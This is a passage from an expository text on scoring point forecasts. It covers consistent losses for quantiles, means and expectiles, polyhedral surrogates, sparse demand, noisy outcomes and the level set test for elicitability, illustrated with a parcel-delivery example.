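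Requiring the loss to be zero at the outcome is only a convention. *The Efficiency Gap* (2020) gives the GPL form with an extra term κ(y), which can be any function of the outcome with a finite expected value. Like the term subtracted earlier for outcomes without a finite mean, κ(y) does not affect which of two reports scores better. Continuity matters more, because we had to start at the outcome and add up slopes on both sides. We need the condition on the slope only for the proof, and some GPL losses that violate it are still consistent.

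Gneiting's slides *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors* use a wind farm as an example, where g(y) is the power generated at wind speed y. The power grows with the cube of the wind speed until it reaches a maximum and then stays constant, so g has a kink where it levels off. An operator who forecasts too much wind has to buy the missing energy, and one who forecasts too little has to sell the surplus at a loss. If both costs are proportional to the energy involved, the loss is GPL and the best forecast of the wind speed is a quantile. But g is flat beyond the kink, so all forecasts in that range have the same loss, and the loss is consistent but not strictly consistent.

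#### Why changing the axis doesn't matter

The function g is harmless because applying an increasing function to every outcome keeps the outcomes in order, so the new quantile is the function applied to the old one. If we square every delivery time, for example, the outcomes become 4, 9, 16, 36 and 400, and the 0.75-quantile goes from 6 to 36. The mean doesn't have this property, since the mean of the squares is 93 but the square of the mean is 49.

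A GPL loss applies pinball loss to g(x) as a forecast of g(Y). The best g(x) is therefore a quantile of g(Y), so the best x is a quantile of Y. The table gives the expected loss in the delivery example for three choices of g, all with α = 0.75.

| Report (days) | g(x) = x | g(x) = x² | g(x) = ln x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.75 | 66.75 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 3.20 | 64.00 | 0.452 |
| 4 | 2.85 | 61.55 | 0.351 |
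| 6 | 2.55 | 58.55 | 0.290 |
| 20 | 3.25 | 76.75 | 0.351 |

The best report is 6 days in every column, but the choice of g can change how the other reports rank, so it matters when someone compares two imperfect forecasts. With g(x) = x², even a report of 2 days scores better than a report of 20. With the logarithm, 20 days scores better than both 2 and 3 and nearly ties with 4.

A bounded g also removes the need for a finite mean. In the earlier example, the waiting time Y exceeds t days with probability 1/t, so 1/Y is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With g(x) = −1/x, the loss at level 1/2 is half the gap between 1/x and 1/y. The expected loss is 0.125 for the median of 2 days, about 0.156 for a report of 4 days and about 0.25 for a report of a thousand days. Gneiting uses a bounded g to prove that quantiles are elicitable among all distributions on an interval, with no condition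 on their tails.

#### Which distributions the proof needs

The derivation requires consistency for two-point distributions, which may seem strange because nobody who forecasts rainfall believes that only two amounts are possible. Osband's own proof required consistency for every distribution with finitely many outcomes. He conjectured that the result would also hold for distributions with densities. Fissler and Ziegel doubt that his approach can show this, and they give a different proof that doesn't rely on finitely many outcomes.

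Their version requires a class of distributions that contains all mixtures of its members. For quantiles, the class must also be varied enough that, for every report x, some distribution in it has F(x) below α and another has F(x) above α. If the expected loss also has a continuous slope, that slope must equal h(x)(F(x) − α). The distributions in the class could all have smooth densities.

Some condition of this kind is necessary. If forecasters only hold symmetric beliefs, such as 2, 4 or 6 days with equal probability, the mean and median coincide, so squared error is consistent for the median even though it isn't GPL. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2017) shows that many other symmetric convex losses also work, including any weighted average of absolute and squared error. The principle doesn't apply here because a mixture of two symmetric distributions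 with different centres usually isn't symmetric. Someone who is certain that all beliefs will be symmetric therefore has many more losses to choose from for the median, but squared error becomes the wrong choice if even one belief is skewed.

### When g has to be a straight line

So far, a loss for quantiles can be curved, as long as the curve comes from g. Either of two common requirements rules this out, leaving only positive multiples of pinball loss.

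#### If the loss depends only on the error

If the loss depends only on x − y, a promise one day too long always has the same loss. The loss with g(x) = x² does not meet this condition. At α = 0.75, a promise one day too long has a loss of 0.25 × (9 − 4) = 1.25 if the parcel took 2 days, but 0.25 × (441 − 400) = 10.25 if it took 20.

For a report that is too high by d, the GPL loss is (1 − α)(g(y + d) − g(y)). If the loss depends only on the error, the difference g(y + d) − g(y) must be the same for every y. Call it k(d). A step of d followed by a step of e is a step of d + e, so

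k(d + e) = k(d) + k(e).

Doubling the step therefore doubles k, and halving the step halves it. The same reasoning gives k(d) = cd for every fraction d, where c is the value of k for a step of one day. Since g never decreases, k(d) for any other d must lie between the values of k at the fractions just below and just above d, so k(d) = cd for every d. This makes g a straight line with slope c. If c is zero, the loss is always zero, and otherwise it is c times the pinball loss.

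Fissler and Ziegel's 2017 paper reports that when a statistic is a single number, requiring the loss to respect a symmetry of the statistic often leaves only one loss, apart from a positive factor and a term that depends only on the outcome. For quantiles, the symmetry is that adding a day to every delivery time adds a day to every quantile.

#### If the loss is convex in the report

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never lies below the graph. Convex losses are popular because an average of convex functions is convex, which makes its minimum easier to find.

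Suppose a GPL loss is convex in the report for every outcome. Take any two numbers a and b, with a less than b.

1. For the outcome a, every report between a and b is too high, and the loss is (1 − α)(g(x) − g(a)). This is convex only if g is convex between a and b.
2. For the outcome b, every report between a and b is too low, and the loss is α(g(b) − g(x)). The minus sign in front of g(x) means that this is convex only if g is concave between a and b.

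A function that is both convex and concave is a straight line. Since a and b were arbitrary, g is a straight line everywhere.

The example with g(x) = x² fails on the second step. If a delivery takes 20 days, a promise of x days that is too short has a loss of 0.75 × (400 − x²), which is concave in x rather than convex. With the logarithm, the loss is concave for promises that are too long.

In the delivery example, g must be straight from 2 to 20 days if the loss is convex for just two outcomes, 2 and 20 days. g could still bend outside that range, but no sensible promise would fall there.

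Even when g is curved, the expected loss is lowest at the quantile. Its slope is h(x)(F(x) − α), and h is never negative, so the expected loss never rises before the quantile and never falls after it. A curved g causes difficulty when the report is the output of a formula with several adjustable numbers, because the average loss can then have several separate low points.

So a loss for quantiles must be piecewise linear only after the axis is transformed by g. A curved g gives a curved loss, but a loss that is convex, or that depends only on the error, must be pinball loss.

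### Why the corner can't be rounded off

Pinball loss has a corner at the outcome, which causes difficulty for methods that rely on the slope changing smoothly. Replacing the corner with a small curve removes this difficulty, but the result is no longer a loss for a quantile.

In any GPL loss with a smooth g, the slope changes from −αh(y) to (1 − α)h(y) as the report passes the outcome y. This is a change of h(y), so the loss has a corner at y unless h(y) is zero. A strictly consistent loss can lack a corner at a single outcome. For example, g(x) = (x − 6)³ is strictly increasing, so its loss is strictly consistent, but the loss has no corner for a delivery that takes exactly 6 days. Removing the corner for every outcome in a range would require h to be zero throughout that range. All reports in the range would then have the same loss, and the forecaster would have no reason to prefer one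 over another.

A rounded corner would also need slopes between the two allowed values. An outcome just above the report would then affect the expected slope less than an outcome far above it, so the best report would depend partly on how far away the outcomes are.

The Huber loss, for example, is half the squared error for errors up to some limit k and continues as a straight line beyond that. For k = 2 days, the best report in the delivery example is about 4.33 days instead of the median, 4. The errors are then 2.33, 1.33, 0.33, −1.67 and −15.67 days. The slope for each error equals the error, capped at 2 in either direction, and the slopes sum to zero at the best report: 2 + 1.33 + 0.33 − 1.67 − 2 = 0, apart from rounding. If k is 13 days or more, no error at the best report exceeds the limit, so the best report is the mean, 7.

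*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) treats the best report under such a loss as a statistic, the Huber functional, and describes all the losses consistent for it. Huber functionals range from quantiles at one extreme to expectiles, which include the mean, at the other. When k is small, the difference between the Huber functional and a quantile may be small enough to ignore. With k = 1, the best report in the delivery example happens to be exactly 4.

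The pinball loss is piecewise linear for each outcome, but averaging it over outcomes that have a density gives an *expected* loss with a rounded bottom. The same quantile still minimizes this expected loss.

### When only finitely many outcomes are possible

The delivery can take only 2, 3, 4, 6 or 20 days. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, the expected pinball loss is also piecewise linear, because its slope changes only at those outcomes. At α = 0.75, the expected loss for the delivery has six straight pieces, with slopes −0.75, −0.55, −0.35, −0.15, 0.05 and 0.25.

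Mathematicians call a convex function with finitely many straight (or, in higher dimensions, flat) pieces polyhedral. The expected pinball loss always reaches its minimum at a corner, so one of the five delivery times is a best report whatever probabilities the forecaster gives them. The forecaster can therefore find a best report by trying five numbers. With squared error, no finite list of reports would be enough, because the best report is the mean, which can be any number from 2 to 20 depending on the probabilities.

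Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2022) study this connection in general in *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates*. Their interest comes from machine learning, where a program often has to choose from a finite list of options, such as the possible labels for a picture. They call a loss whose reports come from such a list a discrete loss. Minimizing a discrete loss directly is often too slow, so programmers minimize a convex loss on ordinary numbers and translate the result into one of the options.

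In their terms, a convex loss *embeds* a discrete loss if we can assign each option to its own point so that two conditions hold:

- The convex loss at that point equals the discrete loss of the option, for every outcome.
- The option is a best choice under the discrete loss exactly when its point is a best report under the convex loss.

(If some options are redundant, it is enough to do this for a set that always contains a best choice.)

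Suppose a shop can promise only 2, 3, 4, 6 or 20 days on its website, and scores each promise by pinball loss at level 0.75. A promise of 6 days has losses of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0 and 10.5 for outcomes of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 20 days, respectively. Ordinary pinball loss, which accepts any number as a report, embeds this discrete loss by mapping each promise to the same number.

Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that every polyhedral loss embeds some discrete loss, and that every discrete loss has a polyhedral loss that embeds it. Their proof uses the Bayes risk, which is the lowest expected loss that any report can achieve, as a function of the forecaster's probabilities.

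In a simpler case, the delivery takes either 2 days or 20 days, with probability p of taking 20. Under pinball loss at level 0.75, a report of 2 has an expected loss of 13.5p, and a report of 20 has an expected loss of 4.5(1 − p). The Bayes risk is the smaller of these two. Its graph consists of two straight lines that meet at a peak at p = 0.25, where the best report switches from 2 to 20. Under squared error, the Bayes risk is the variance, 324p(1 − p). Its graph is a smooth arch because the best report shifts gradually as p changes.

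In general, a finite list of reports produces a Bayes risk with finitely many flat pieces, one for each report that is ever the best. *An Embedding Framework for Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2019), an earlier version of the work, shows that a loss embeds a discrete loss exactly when its Bayes risk has this form. The paper also constructs a polyhedral loss from a discrete one by finding a convex loss with the same Bayes risk. This construction always works, but a report may then have to consist of several numbers, possibly as many as there are outcomes.

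#### Translating a report back into an option

Translating a report back to the finite list can turn a nearly optimal report into a worse option. Suppose a model outputs 5.99 days at α = 0.75. Its expected loss is 2.5515, almost as low as the 2.55 for 6 days. Rounding down to the next available promise would turn 5.99 into 4, with an expected loss of 2.85, while rounding to the nearest promise gives 6. Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that every polyhedral loss has a safe translation rule, which always turns reports whose expected loss is close enough to the lowest into a best option.

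#### How far the finite view goes

The theorem isn't specific to pinball loss. With five possible outcomes, the expected value of a GPL loss with a curved g is also lowest at one of those outcomes, as the table for x² and ln x illustrates. Its Bayes risk therefore has finitely many flat pieces, and the loss embeds a discrete loss even though it isn't polyhedral. This agrees with the general result that a loss for quantiles may be curved if the curve comes from g.

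Not every polyhedral loss is a loss for a quantile. Suppose a customer ignores errors of up to one day and minds larger ones in proportion to the excess. This loss is convex and has three straight pieces. If a parcel takes 2 days with probability 0.6 and 4 days with probability 0.4, promising the median of 2 days gives an expected loss of 0.4, but promising 3 days gives no loss because the error is never more than a day. The pieces of a loss for quantiles must meet at the outcome and nowhere else, unless g itself has a kink.

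Finocchiaro and colleagues assume that the number of possible outcomes is finite. This is reasonable for labels and for delivery times counted in whole days up to some maximum. For a temperature or a waiting time measured on a continuous scale, the median can be any of infinitely many numbers, so no finite list of reports contains a best report for every distribution. Osband's principle and the GPL theorem still apply to continuous outcomes.

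## How squared error differs: the mean against the median

Under absolute error, an outcome affects the best report only through the side of the report on which it falls. Under squared error, its distance from the report matters too. If we raise the report from x to x + h, the squared error changes by

(x + h − y)² − (x − y)² = 2h(x − y) + h².

For small h the last term is negligible. Taking the expected value and dividing by h gives the slope of the expected squared error, 2(x − m), where m is the mean. The slope is negative below the mean and positive above it, so only reporting the mean minimizes the expected squared error.

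At a report of 4 days in the delivery example, the slope of the average squared error is 2(4 − 7) = −6. The 20-day delivery contributes −6.4 and the other four contribute only +0.4. Under absolute error, every outcome above or below the report contributes the same amount to the slope in absolute value, however far away it is, and 4 days is already the best report.

Adding up the slope from m to x gives

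expected squared error of x = variance + (x − m)².

In the delivery example, the expected squared error is 44 + (x − 7)². Reports of 4 and 10 days both have an expected loss of 53, because both are three days from the mean. Reports equally far from the mean have the same expected loss whatever the shape of the distribution, whereas under pinball loss a report two days below the quantile can have the same expected loss as one six days above it. Fissler and Ziegel prove that, under some regularity conditions, squared error is the only loss for the mean that always ranks reports by their distance from the mean, apart from a positive factor and a term that depends only on the outcome.

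### Extreme outcomes

If the slowest delivery takes 200 days instead of 20, the mean rises from 7 to 43 days, while the median stays at 4. No delivery takes close to 43 days, and four of the five take 6 days or less.

Whether this is a fault of the mean depends on what the number is for. A warehouse that pays €1 a day to store each parcel until delivery, and handles 1,000 such parcels, should use the mean and budget €43,000. The median would give €4,000, less than a tenth of that. Totals and averages need the mean because a single very large outcome adds its full amount to the total.

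The mean of 43 days is less useful to a customer waiting for one parcel. The median is also safer if the 200 might be a typing error for 20, because the median is 4 days either way. But this doesn't help if the 200 days are real and somebody has to pay for them.

The median is sensitive to small changes in probability near the middle of the distribution. If a parcel takes 2 days with probability 0.51 and 20 days with probability 0.49, the median is 2 days. Swapping the two probabilities raises the median to 20 days, but raises the mean only from 10.82 to 11.18. Some other quantiles are also sensitive to extreme outcomes. When the slowest delivery goes from 20 to 200 days, so does the 0.81-quantile.

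Extreme outcomes also affect comparisons between forecasters. Suppose one forecaster always reports 4 days and another always reports 7. On a 2-day delivery, the first has the lower squared error by 21. On a 200-day delivery, the second has the lower squared error by 1,167, enough to outweigh 55 of the 2-day deliveries. Under absolute error, the two differ by 3 on each delivery. One or two cases may therefore decide the ranking when squared error is used on a small sample.

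### The losses that are consistent for the mean

Squared error isn't the only loss for the mean. The others come from convex functions. Take a convex function φ and draw its tangent at the report x. The tangent never lies above the curve, and the vertical gap between them at the outcome y is

L(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

This is a Bregman loss. With φ(t) = t², it is y² − x² − 2x(y − x), which simplifies to (x − y)².

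The proof that every Bregman loss is consistent for the mean is short, and Ziegel gives a version of it. The outcome enters the last term only as y itself, so the expected loss of a report x is

E φ(Y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(m − x).

For the report m, the last term vanishes and the expected loss is E φ(Y) − φ(m). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

φ(m) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(m − x).

This is again the gap between the curve and its tangent at m, so it can't be negative. If φ is strictly convex, the gap is zero only when x = m, and the loss is strictly consistent.

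The converse is harder to prove. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that a loss that is consistent for the mean must be a Bregman loss, under the same smoothness conditions as in the theorem for quantiles. This also follows from Osband's principle, with x − y as the identification function. Gneiting notes that John Maynard Keynes had derived the same formula in 1911, while working out which probability distributions make the arithmetic mean the "most probable value".

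Bregman losses can treat errors very differently. With φ(t) = −ln t, which requires positive outcomes, the loss is

y/x − ln(y/x) − 1.

Economists who forecast the volatility of financial assets call this QLIKE. In the delivery example, its expected value is about 0.35 for a report of 7 days, 0.54 for 4 days and 0.41 for 10 days. The mean is still best, but a report three days too low now does worse than one three days too high.

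Choosing a suitable φ can also remove the need for a finite variance. Ziegel suggests φ(t) = t²/(1 + |t|), which grows only about as fast as |t| for large values. Its expected value is therefore finite whenever the mean is, so the mean is elicitable for all distributions with a finite mean. Similarly, a bounded g removes the need for a finite mean when scoring quantiles.

#### When only squared error is left

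The slope of a Bregman loss with a smooth φ is φ″(x)(x − y). If the loss depends only on the error x − y, the slope for an error of one day must be the same at every report, so φ″ must be constant and the loss must be a multiple of squared error. Savage also showed that squared error is the only Bregman loss, up to scale, that stays the same when the report and the outcome are swapped.

Pinball loss is the only loss for a quantile that depends on the error alone, just as squared error is for the mean. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) treats the two as the "canonical" losses for their statistics. It also points out that a weaker condition is enough to identify squared error among the losses for the mean. If adding the same number to the outcome and to two competing reports never changes the difference between their losses, the loss must be squared error, up to scale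 and a term that depends only on the outcome.

The parallel is less exact for convexity. Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, note that multiples of squared error are the only Bregman losses that are convex in the report when reports and outcomes can be any real numbers. On a bounded range, many other Bregman losses are also convex. For example, φ(t) = t³ gives a convex loss if all reports and outcomes lie between 10 and 20. A convex loss for a quantile has to be pinball loss even on a bounded range.

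### Gneiting's simulation

In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset, a pessimist who knew nothing beat a well-informed statistician on absolute error. We can now work out why. The asset's value on day t is Y = Z², where Z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The variance changes from day to day according to

σ²(today) = 0.20 Z²(yesterday) + 0.75 σ²(yesterday) + 0.05,

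so a turbulent day tends to precede another one. In the long run σ² averages 1.

The statistician reports the true mean, σ², while the optimist always reports 5 and the pessimist always reports 0.05. The fourth forecaster, whom Gneiting calls Mr. Bayes, also knows σ² but reports whatever is best for the loss in use. The table gives their average losses over 100,000 days. Relative error is |x − y|/x, which divides by the report x instead of the outcome y.

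| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Of the first three, the pessimist wins on absolute percentage error as well as absolute error, and the optimist wins on relative error.

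About 68% of the values of Z² fall below the mean, σ², and the median is only 0.455σ². When σ² is 1, the statistician's report of 1 is far above the median and the pessimist's 0.05 is far below it. Their expected absolute errors are almost equal, at about 0.968 for the statistician and 0.962 for the pessimist. Reporting the median would reduce the expected error to 0.857. The pessimist does better in expectation when σ² is below about 1.2, and the statistician does better on more volatile days. Over the whole run, the pessimist's error is slightly lower.

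The other two columns follow the same pattern. Percentage error becomes enormous when Z² is very close to zero, which favours low reports, so Mr. Bayes reports almost zero (10⁻¹⁰) and averages 1.00. Relative error favours high reports because it divides by the report. The best report is 2.366σ², and the optimist's constant 5 scores better than the true mean.

Ziegel's lecture slides repeat the simulation with a similar outcome. The statistician, the pessimist and Mr. Bayes have average absolute errors of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.83. The statistician's average squared error changes much more between runs, from 5.07 to 3.75, probably because a few very volatile days account for much of the total.

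Gneiting also scored the forecasters with various other Bregman losses and with various GPL losses for the median. Mr. Bayes scored best in both groups, reporting the true mean for the Bregman losses and the true median for the GPL losses, so the reversal doesn't mean that absolute error is a bad loss.

### Sparse demand

The gap between the mean and the median causes the most trouble when zero is the most common outcome. Suppose a shop sells 0, 1 or 4 units of an item in a week, with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The median is 0 and the mean is 1.

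| Report | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Under absolute error, the best forecast for a single item is that the shop will sell none, which is also the most likely result in any week. If the shop plans its deliveries by adding up these forecasts for 100 such items, the medians add up to 0, while expected sales are 100 units. If the items sell independently, total sales will usually be between 70 and 130.

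The median of the *total* would be close to 100, so the problem comes from adding the medians. The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, but this generally isn't true of medians.

As in the newsvendor problem, the shop's costs determine which quantile of demand to stock for each item, so neither number is enough to set the stock level. For example, the quantile is 1 unit at level 0.75 and 4 units at level 0.9.

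Forecasters of spare parts and slow-selling goods know this problem well. *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) observes that a flat forecast of zero is frequently "best" on absolute error when demand is very sparse. The organizers of the M5 forecasting competition, whose data included many series with sparse demand, scored point forecasts with a scaled version of squared error.

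TimesFM-3, a general-purpose forecasting model with 330 million parameters that Google released in August 2026, for example, gives a median as its point forecast by default. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested it on simulated demand that was zero in about 70% of periods and averaged 5 units in the others, so the overall mean was 1.5. They used 200 series at each of four lengths, and the table gives the range of results across those lengths. They divided the errors by those of a simple benchmark on past data. A negative bias means the forecasts were too low.

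| Forecast | Absolute error | Root mean squared error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.668 to 0.718 | 0.785 to 0.825 | −0.72 to −0.67 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683 to 0.780 | 0.774 to 0.806 | −0.67 to −0.57 |
| TimesFM-3, average of its nine deciles | 0.915 to 1.002 | 0.694 to 0.760 | −0.06 to −0.01 |
| Mean of past demand | 0.924 to 0.975 | 0.692 to 0.744 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

TimesFM-3 had a lower absolute error than every conventional method in the study, but a higher one than a forecast of zero. A shop that stocked according to its medians would have run out repeatedly. The second and third rows use the same predictive distributions from the same model. Replacing the median with the average of the nine deciles (the 10th to the 90th percentile), which approximates the mean, removed nearly all of the bias and improved the squared error, but made the absolute error much worse.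 Judged by absolute error alone, the change would have looked like a mistake.

With real data, the cause of such a reversal is harder to find. In *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?* (2026), the machine-learning method CatBoost ranked first on absolute error but did poorly on squared error. The paper attributes this to occasional large errors. But forecasts close to the median would produce the same pattern, because they are far too low whenever a large order arrives. The average bias would help distinguish the two explanations.

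*Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) proposes comparing forecasts with mean demand instead of each period's demand. In the shop example, a report of 1 would have no error and a report of 0 would have an error of 1, even under absolute error. This works well in simulations, where the mean is known. With real sales, an evaluator must first estimate the mean, which squared error doesn't require.

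### Expectiles

Pinball loss weights the two sides of absolute error differently, and we can do the same with squared error. For a level τ between 0 and 1, the asymmetric squared error is τ(y − x)² when the outcome is at or above the report and (1 − τ)(x − y)² when it is below. The best report is the τ-expectile, the number t that satisfies

τ × E(amount by which Y exceeds t) = (1 − τ) × E(amount by which Y falls short of t),

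where each amount counts as zero if the outcome is on the other side. At τ = 1/2, the expected excess equals the expected shortfall, which makes t the mean.

Expectiles, like the mean, are sensitive to extreme outcomes because they depend on how far away each outcome is. If the slowest delivery takes 200 days instead of 20, the 0.75-expectile rises from about 10.7 days to about 87.9, while the 0.75-quantile stays at 6. Even the 0.25-expectile rises from about 4.8 days to about 18.8.

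Gneiting proved that the losses for expectiles are Bregman losses multiplied by the pinball weights, which are τ when the outcome is above the forecast and 1 − τ when it is below.

| Statistic | Losses consistent for it | The one that depends only on the error |
|---|---|---|
| α-quantile | GPL losses | pinball loss |
| Mean | Bregman losses | squared error |
| τ-expectile | Bregman losses with weights τ and 1 − τ | asymmetric squared error |

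A ratio of costs can set the level of a quantile, but it is harder to say what should set the level of an expectile. Ehm and colleagues derive one from an investment whose profits and losses are taxed differently. Suppose a project will return €2, €3, €4, €6 or €20 with equal probability. Without taxes, an investor who cares only about the expected gain should pay at most the mean, €7. If the state takes half of any profit but gives no relief for losses, a euro of profit counts half as much to the investor as a euro of loss, so τ/(1 − τ) = 1/2 and τ = 1/3. The investor should then pay at most the 1/3-expectile, €5.50, the price at which the expected profit after tax and the expected loss are both €1.50.

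### Outcomes measured with noise

So far we have assumed that the evaluator eventually learns the true outcome, but often they have only an estimate. For example, statistical offices revise economic growth figures for years, and readings from rain gauges and wind meters contain errors.

Suppose a parcel always takes 4 days, but the courier's system records 3 days with probability 3/4 and 7 days with probability 1/4. The records are unbiased, because their mean is 4. One forecaster correctly predicts 4 days and another predicts 3.

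| Report | Absolute error, true time | Absolute error, recorded time | Squared error, true time | Squared error, recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 4 |

The noise reverses the ranking under absolute error because the median of the records is 3. Under squared error, the noise raises both expected losses by 3, so the difference between them is still 1.

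The difference between two squared errors for the same outcome is

(x₁ − y)² − (x₂ − y)² = x₁² − x₂² − 2y(x₁ − x₂).

The y² terms cancel, so the difference is linear in y. Its expected value depends only on the mean of y, which unbiased noise leaves unchanged. The same is true of any Bregman loss, because its only nonlinear term in y is φ(y), which doesn't depend on the report and so cancels.

Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, prove the converse, that among strictly consistent losses, only Bregman losses (plus any term that depends on the outcome alone) keep expected loss differences unchanged under every kind of unbiased noise. They also show that only the same losses meet a weaker requirement, that noise may change the size of the difference but never reverse the ranking.

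For quantiles, they looked for another condition on the noise that would make comparisons safe, and found that none works in general unless the measured outcome has the same distribution as the true one. They therefore advise extreme caution about published comparisons that use absolute error for inflation, economic growth or financial volatility.

In Gneiting's volatility simulation, Z² is an unbiased but very noisy measurement of the variance σ². If we score variance forecasts against Z² with absolute error, the best forecast is 0.455σ², less than half the true variance. With squared error or QLIKE, the best forecast is σ².

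Noise still makes the average loss difference more variable when the loss is a Bregman loss. Hoga and Dimitriadis compared forecasts of American economic growth made one, two and four quarters ahead, using several measures of growth. Forecasts made closer to the quarter being predicted should be better, and the evidence for this was stronger with a measure that combines spending and income data than with less precise measures.

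They remark that the mean is more robust than the median here, although in estimation the median is well known to be more robust. The two facts concern different kinds of error. Unbiased noise doesn't shift the mean on average because the errors cancel. If a clerk occasionally types 200 instead of 20 and never makes the opposite mistake, the errors don't cancel, and the median is the safer choice.

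### Reports restricted to possible outcomes

All Bregman losses have the same best report if the forecaster may give any number, but many forecasters can't. A financial analyst usually has to say "buy", "hold" or "sell", and a shop can't order 0.4 of a cake. Lieli and colleagues asked what happens if the report has to be one of the possible outcomes.

Suppose a parcel takes 20 days with probability 0.3 and 2 days otherwise. The mean, 7.4 days, is the best report under both squared error and QLIKE. Now suppose the forecaster may report only 2 or 20.

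| Loss | Expected loss, report 2 | Expected loss, report 20 | Better report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 97.2 | 226.8 | 2 |
| QLIKE | 2.01 | 0.98 | 20 |

Under squared error, the best allowed report is always the one nearest the mean, so the forecaster should switch to 20 once the probability of 20 exceeds 0.5. QLIKE penalizes a report that is much too low far more than one that is much too high, so the forecaster should switch at about 0.17.

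Lieli and colleagues give a similar example with outcomes of 0 and 1, such as no rain and rain. They use a family of Bregman losses with a parameter a, which approaches squared error as a approaches 0. The forecaster should report 1 when its probability exceeds

1/(1 − e^(−a)) − 1/a.

This is about 0.58 for a = 1 and 0.81 for a = 5. Two forecasters who agree that the chance of rain is 70% would both report 0.7 if they could, but if they have to say yes or no, the one with a = 1 should say yes and the one with a = 5 should say no.

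For the quantile at level 0.75, the best forecast switches at a probability of 0.25 under every strictly consistent GPL loss, just as it does under pinball loss, because at least one of the possible outcomes is always a quantile at that level. The mean, by contrast, often lies between the possible outcomes, and the best substitute then depends on which Bregman loss is used.

Researchers sometimes try to infer a forecaster's loss from the forecasts. Lieli and colleagues prove that a researcher can, in principle, tell any two Bregman losses apart by restricting what the forecaster can report, unless one loss is a multiple of the other. This method can't separate two strictly consistent GPL losses at the same level. For example, a researcher who finds that a government's budget forecasts are 0.7-quantiles still can't conclude that the government's loss is proportional to the error.

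The choice of loss also matters when the mean must be reported in whole units. Under squared error, the best whole-number forecast is the one nearest the mean. Under another Bregman loss it may not be, so the forecaster needs to know the loss as well as the statistic. Rounding can also bring back the problem with sparse demand. If 100 items each have mean sales of 0.4, the rounded forecasts add up to 0, while expected total sales are 40.

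## Checking whether a statistic can be scored at all

Quantiles, means and expectiles each minimize the expected value of a whole family of losses. Several other common statistics, including the variance, have no such loss. A short test can identify many of these statistics without searching through possible losses one by one.

### The level set test

Suppose a shop uses two couriers, whose delivery times have distributions F₀ and F₁, and gives each parcel to the second courier with probability p. For a customer who doesn't know which courier has the parcel, the delivery time has the mixture distribution F_p = (1 − p)F₀ + pF₁.

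If an elicitable statistic has the value t for both F₀ and F₁, it must also have the value t for every mixture of them. The distributions that share a value of a statistic form a level set, so any mixture of two members of a level set must also belong to it. Gneiting traces this condition to Osband's thesis.

The proof takes two steps. The expected loss of any report x is linear in the distribution:

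expected loss under F_p = (1 − p) × (expected loss under F₀) + p × (expected loss under F₁).

If t is a best report under both F₀ and F₁, it minimizes both terms on the right, so it is also a best report under F_p. Under a strictly consistent loss, the best reports are exactly the values of the statistic, so t is a value of the statistic for F_p.

The mean passes the test, because if both couriers take 7 days on average, so does a parcel that may be with either. Quantiles pass too. A value t is an α-quantile if the probability strictly below t is at most α and the probability at or below t is at least α. If both conditions hold for each courier, they also hold for any weighted average of the couriers' probabilities.

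When a statistic can have several values, the same reasoning gives a stricter test. If F₀ and F₁ share any values, the values for their mixture must be exactly the shared ones. This is because a report that ties with a shared value t under the mixture must also tie with t under both F₀ and F₁, since a higher loss under one could not be offset by a lower loss under the other. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, use this version to study prediction intervals. We can check it for medians. If one courier takes 2 or 6 days with equal probability, every number from 2 to 6 is a median. If another takes 4 or 10 days with equal probability, every number from 4 to 10 is a median. An even mixture has the outcomes 2, 4, 6 and 10, and its medians run from 4 to 6, which is where the two ranges overlap.

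### Statistics that fail

Suppose one courier always delivers on the same day (0 days) and another always takes 10 days. For each courier, the variance and the interquartile range (the distance between the 0.25-quantile and the 0.75-quantile) are both 0. For an even mixture of the two, the variance is 25 and the interquartile range is 10 days. Both statistics fail the test, so neither is elicitable.

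A loss for the variance would have to make 0 the best report both when the outcome is certain to be 0 and when it is certain to be 10. A report of 0 would then have the lowest loss whichever of the two outcomes occurred, so a forecaster who couldn't tell the couriers apart would have no reason to report the correct variance, 25.

Whether a statistic can be scored depends on which beliefs we allow. For example, if every forecaster's distribution has a mean of 0, the variance is the mean of Y², and we can score it with the squared error between the report and y².

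Gneiting notes that the sum of two different quantiles generally fails as well. This rules out a loss for the midpoint between the quartiles. For example, one parcel always takes 5 days, and another takes 0 days with probability 0.7 and 10 days with probability 0.3. The quartiles are 5 and 5 for the first and 0 and 10 for the second, so the midpoint is 5 for both. An even mixture of the two distributions has quartiles of 0 and 5, so its midpoint is 2.5.

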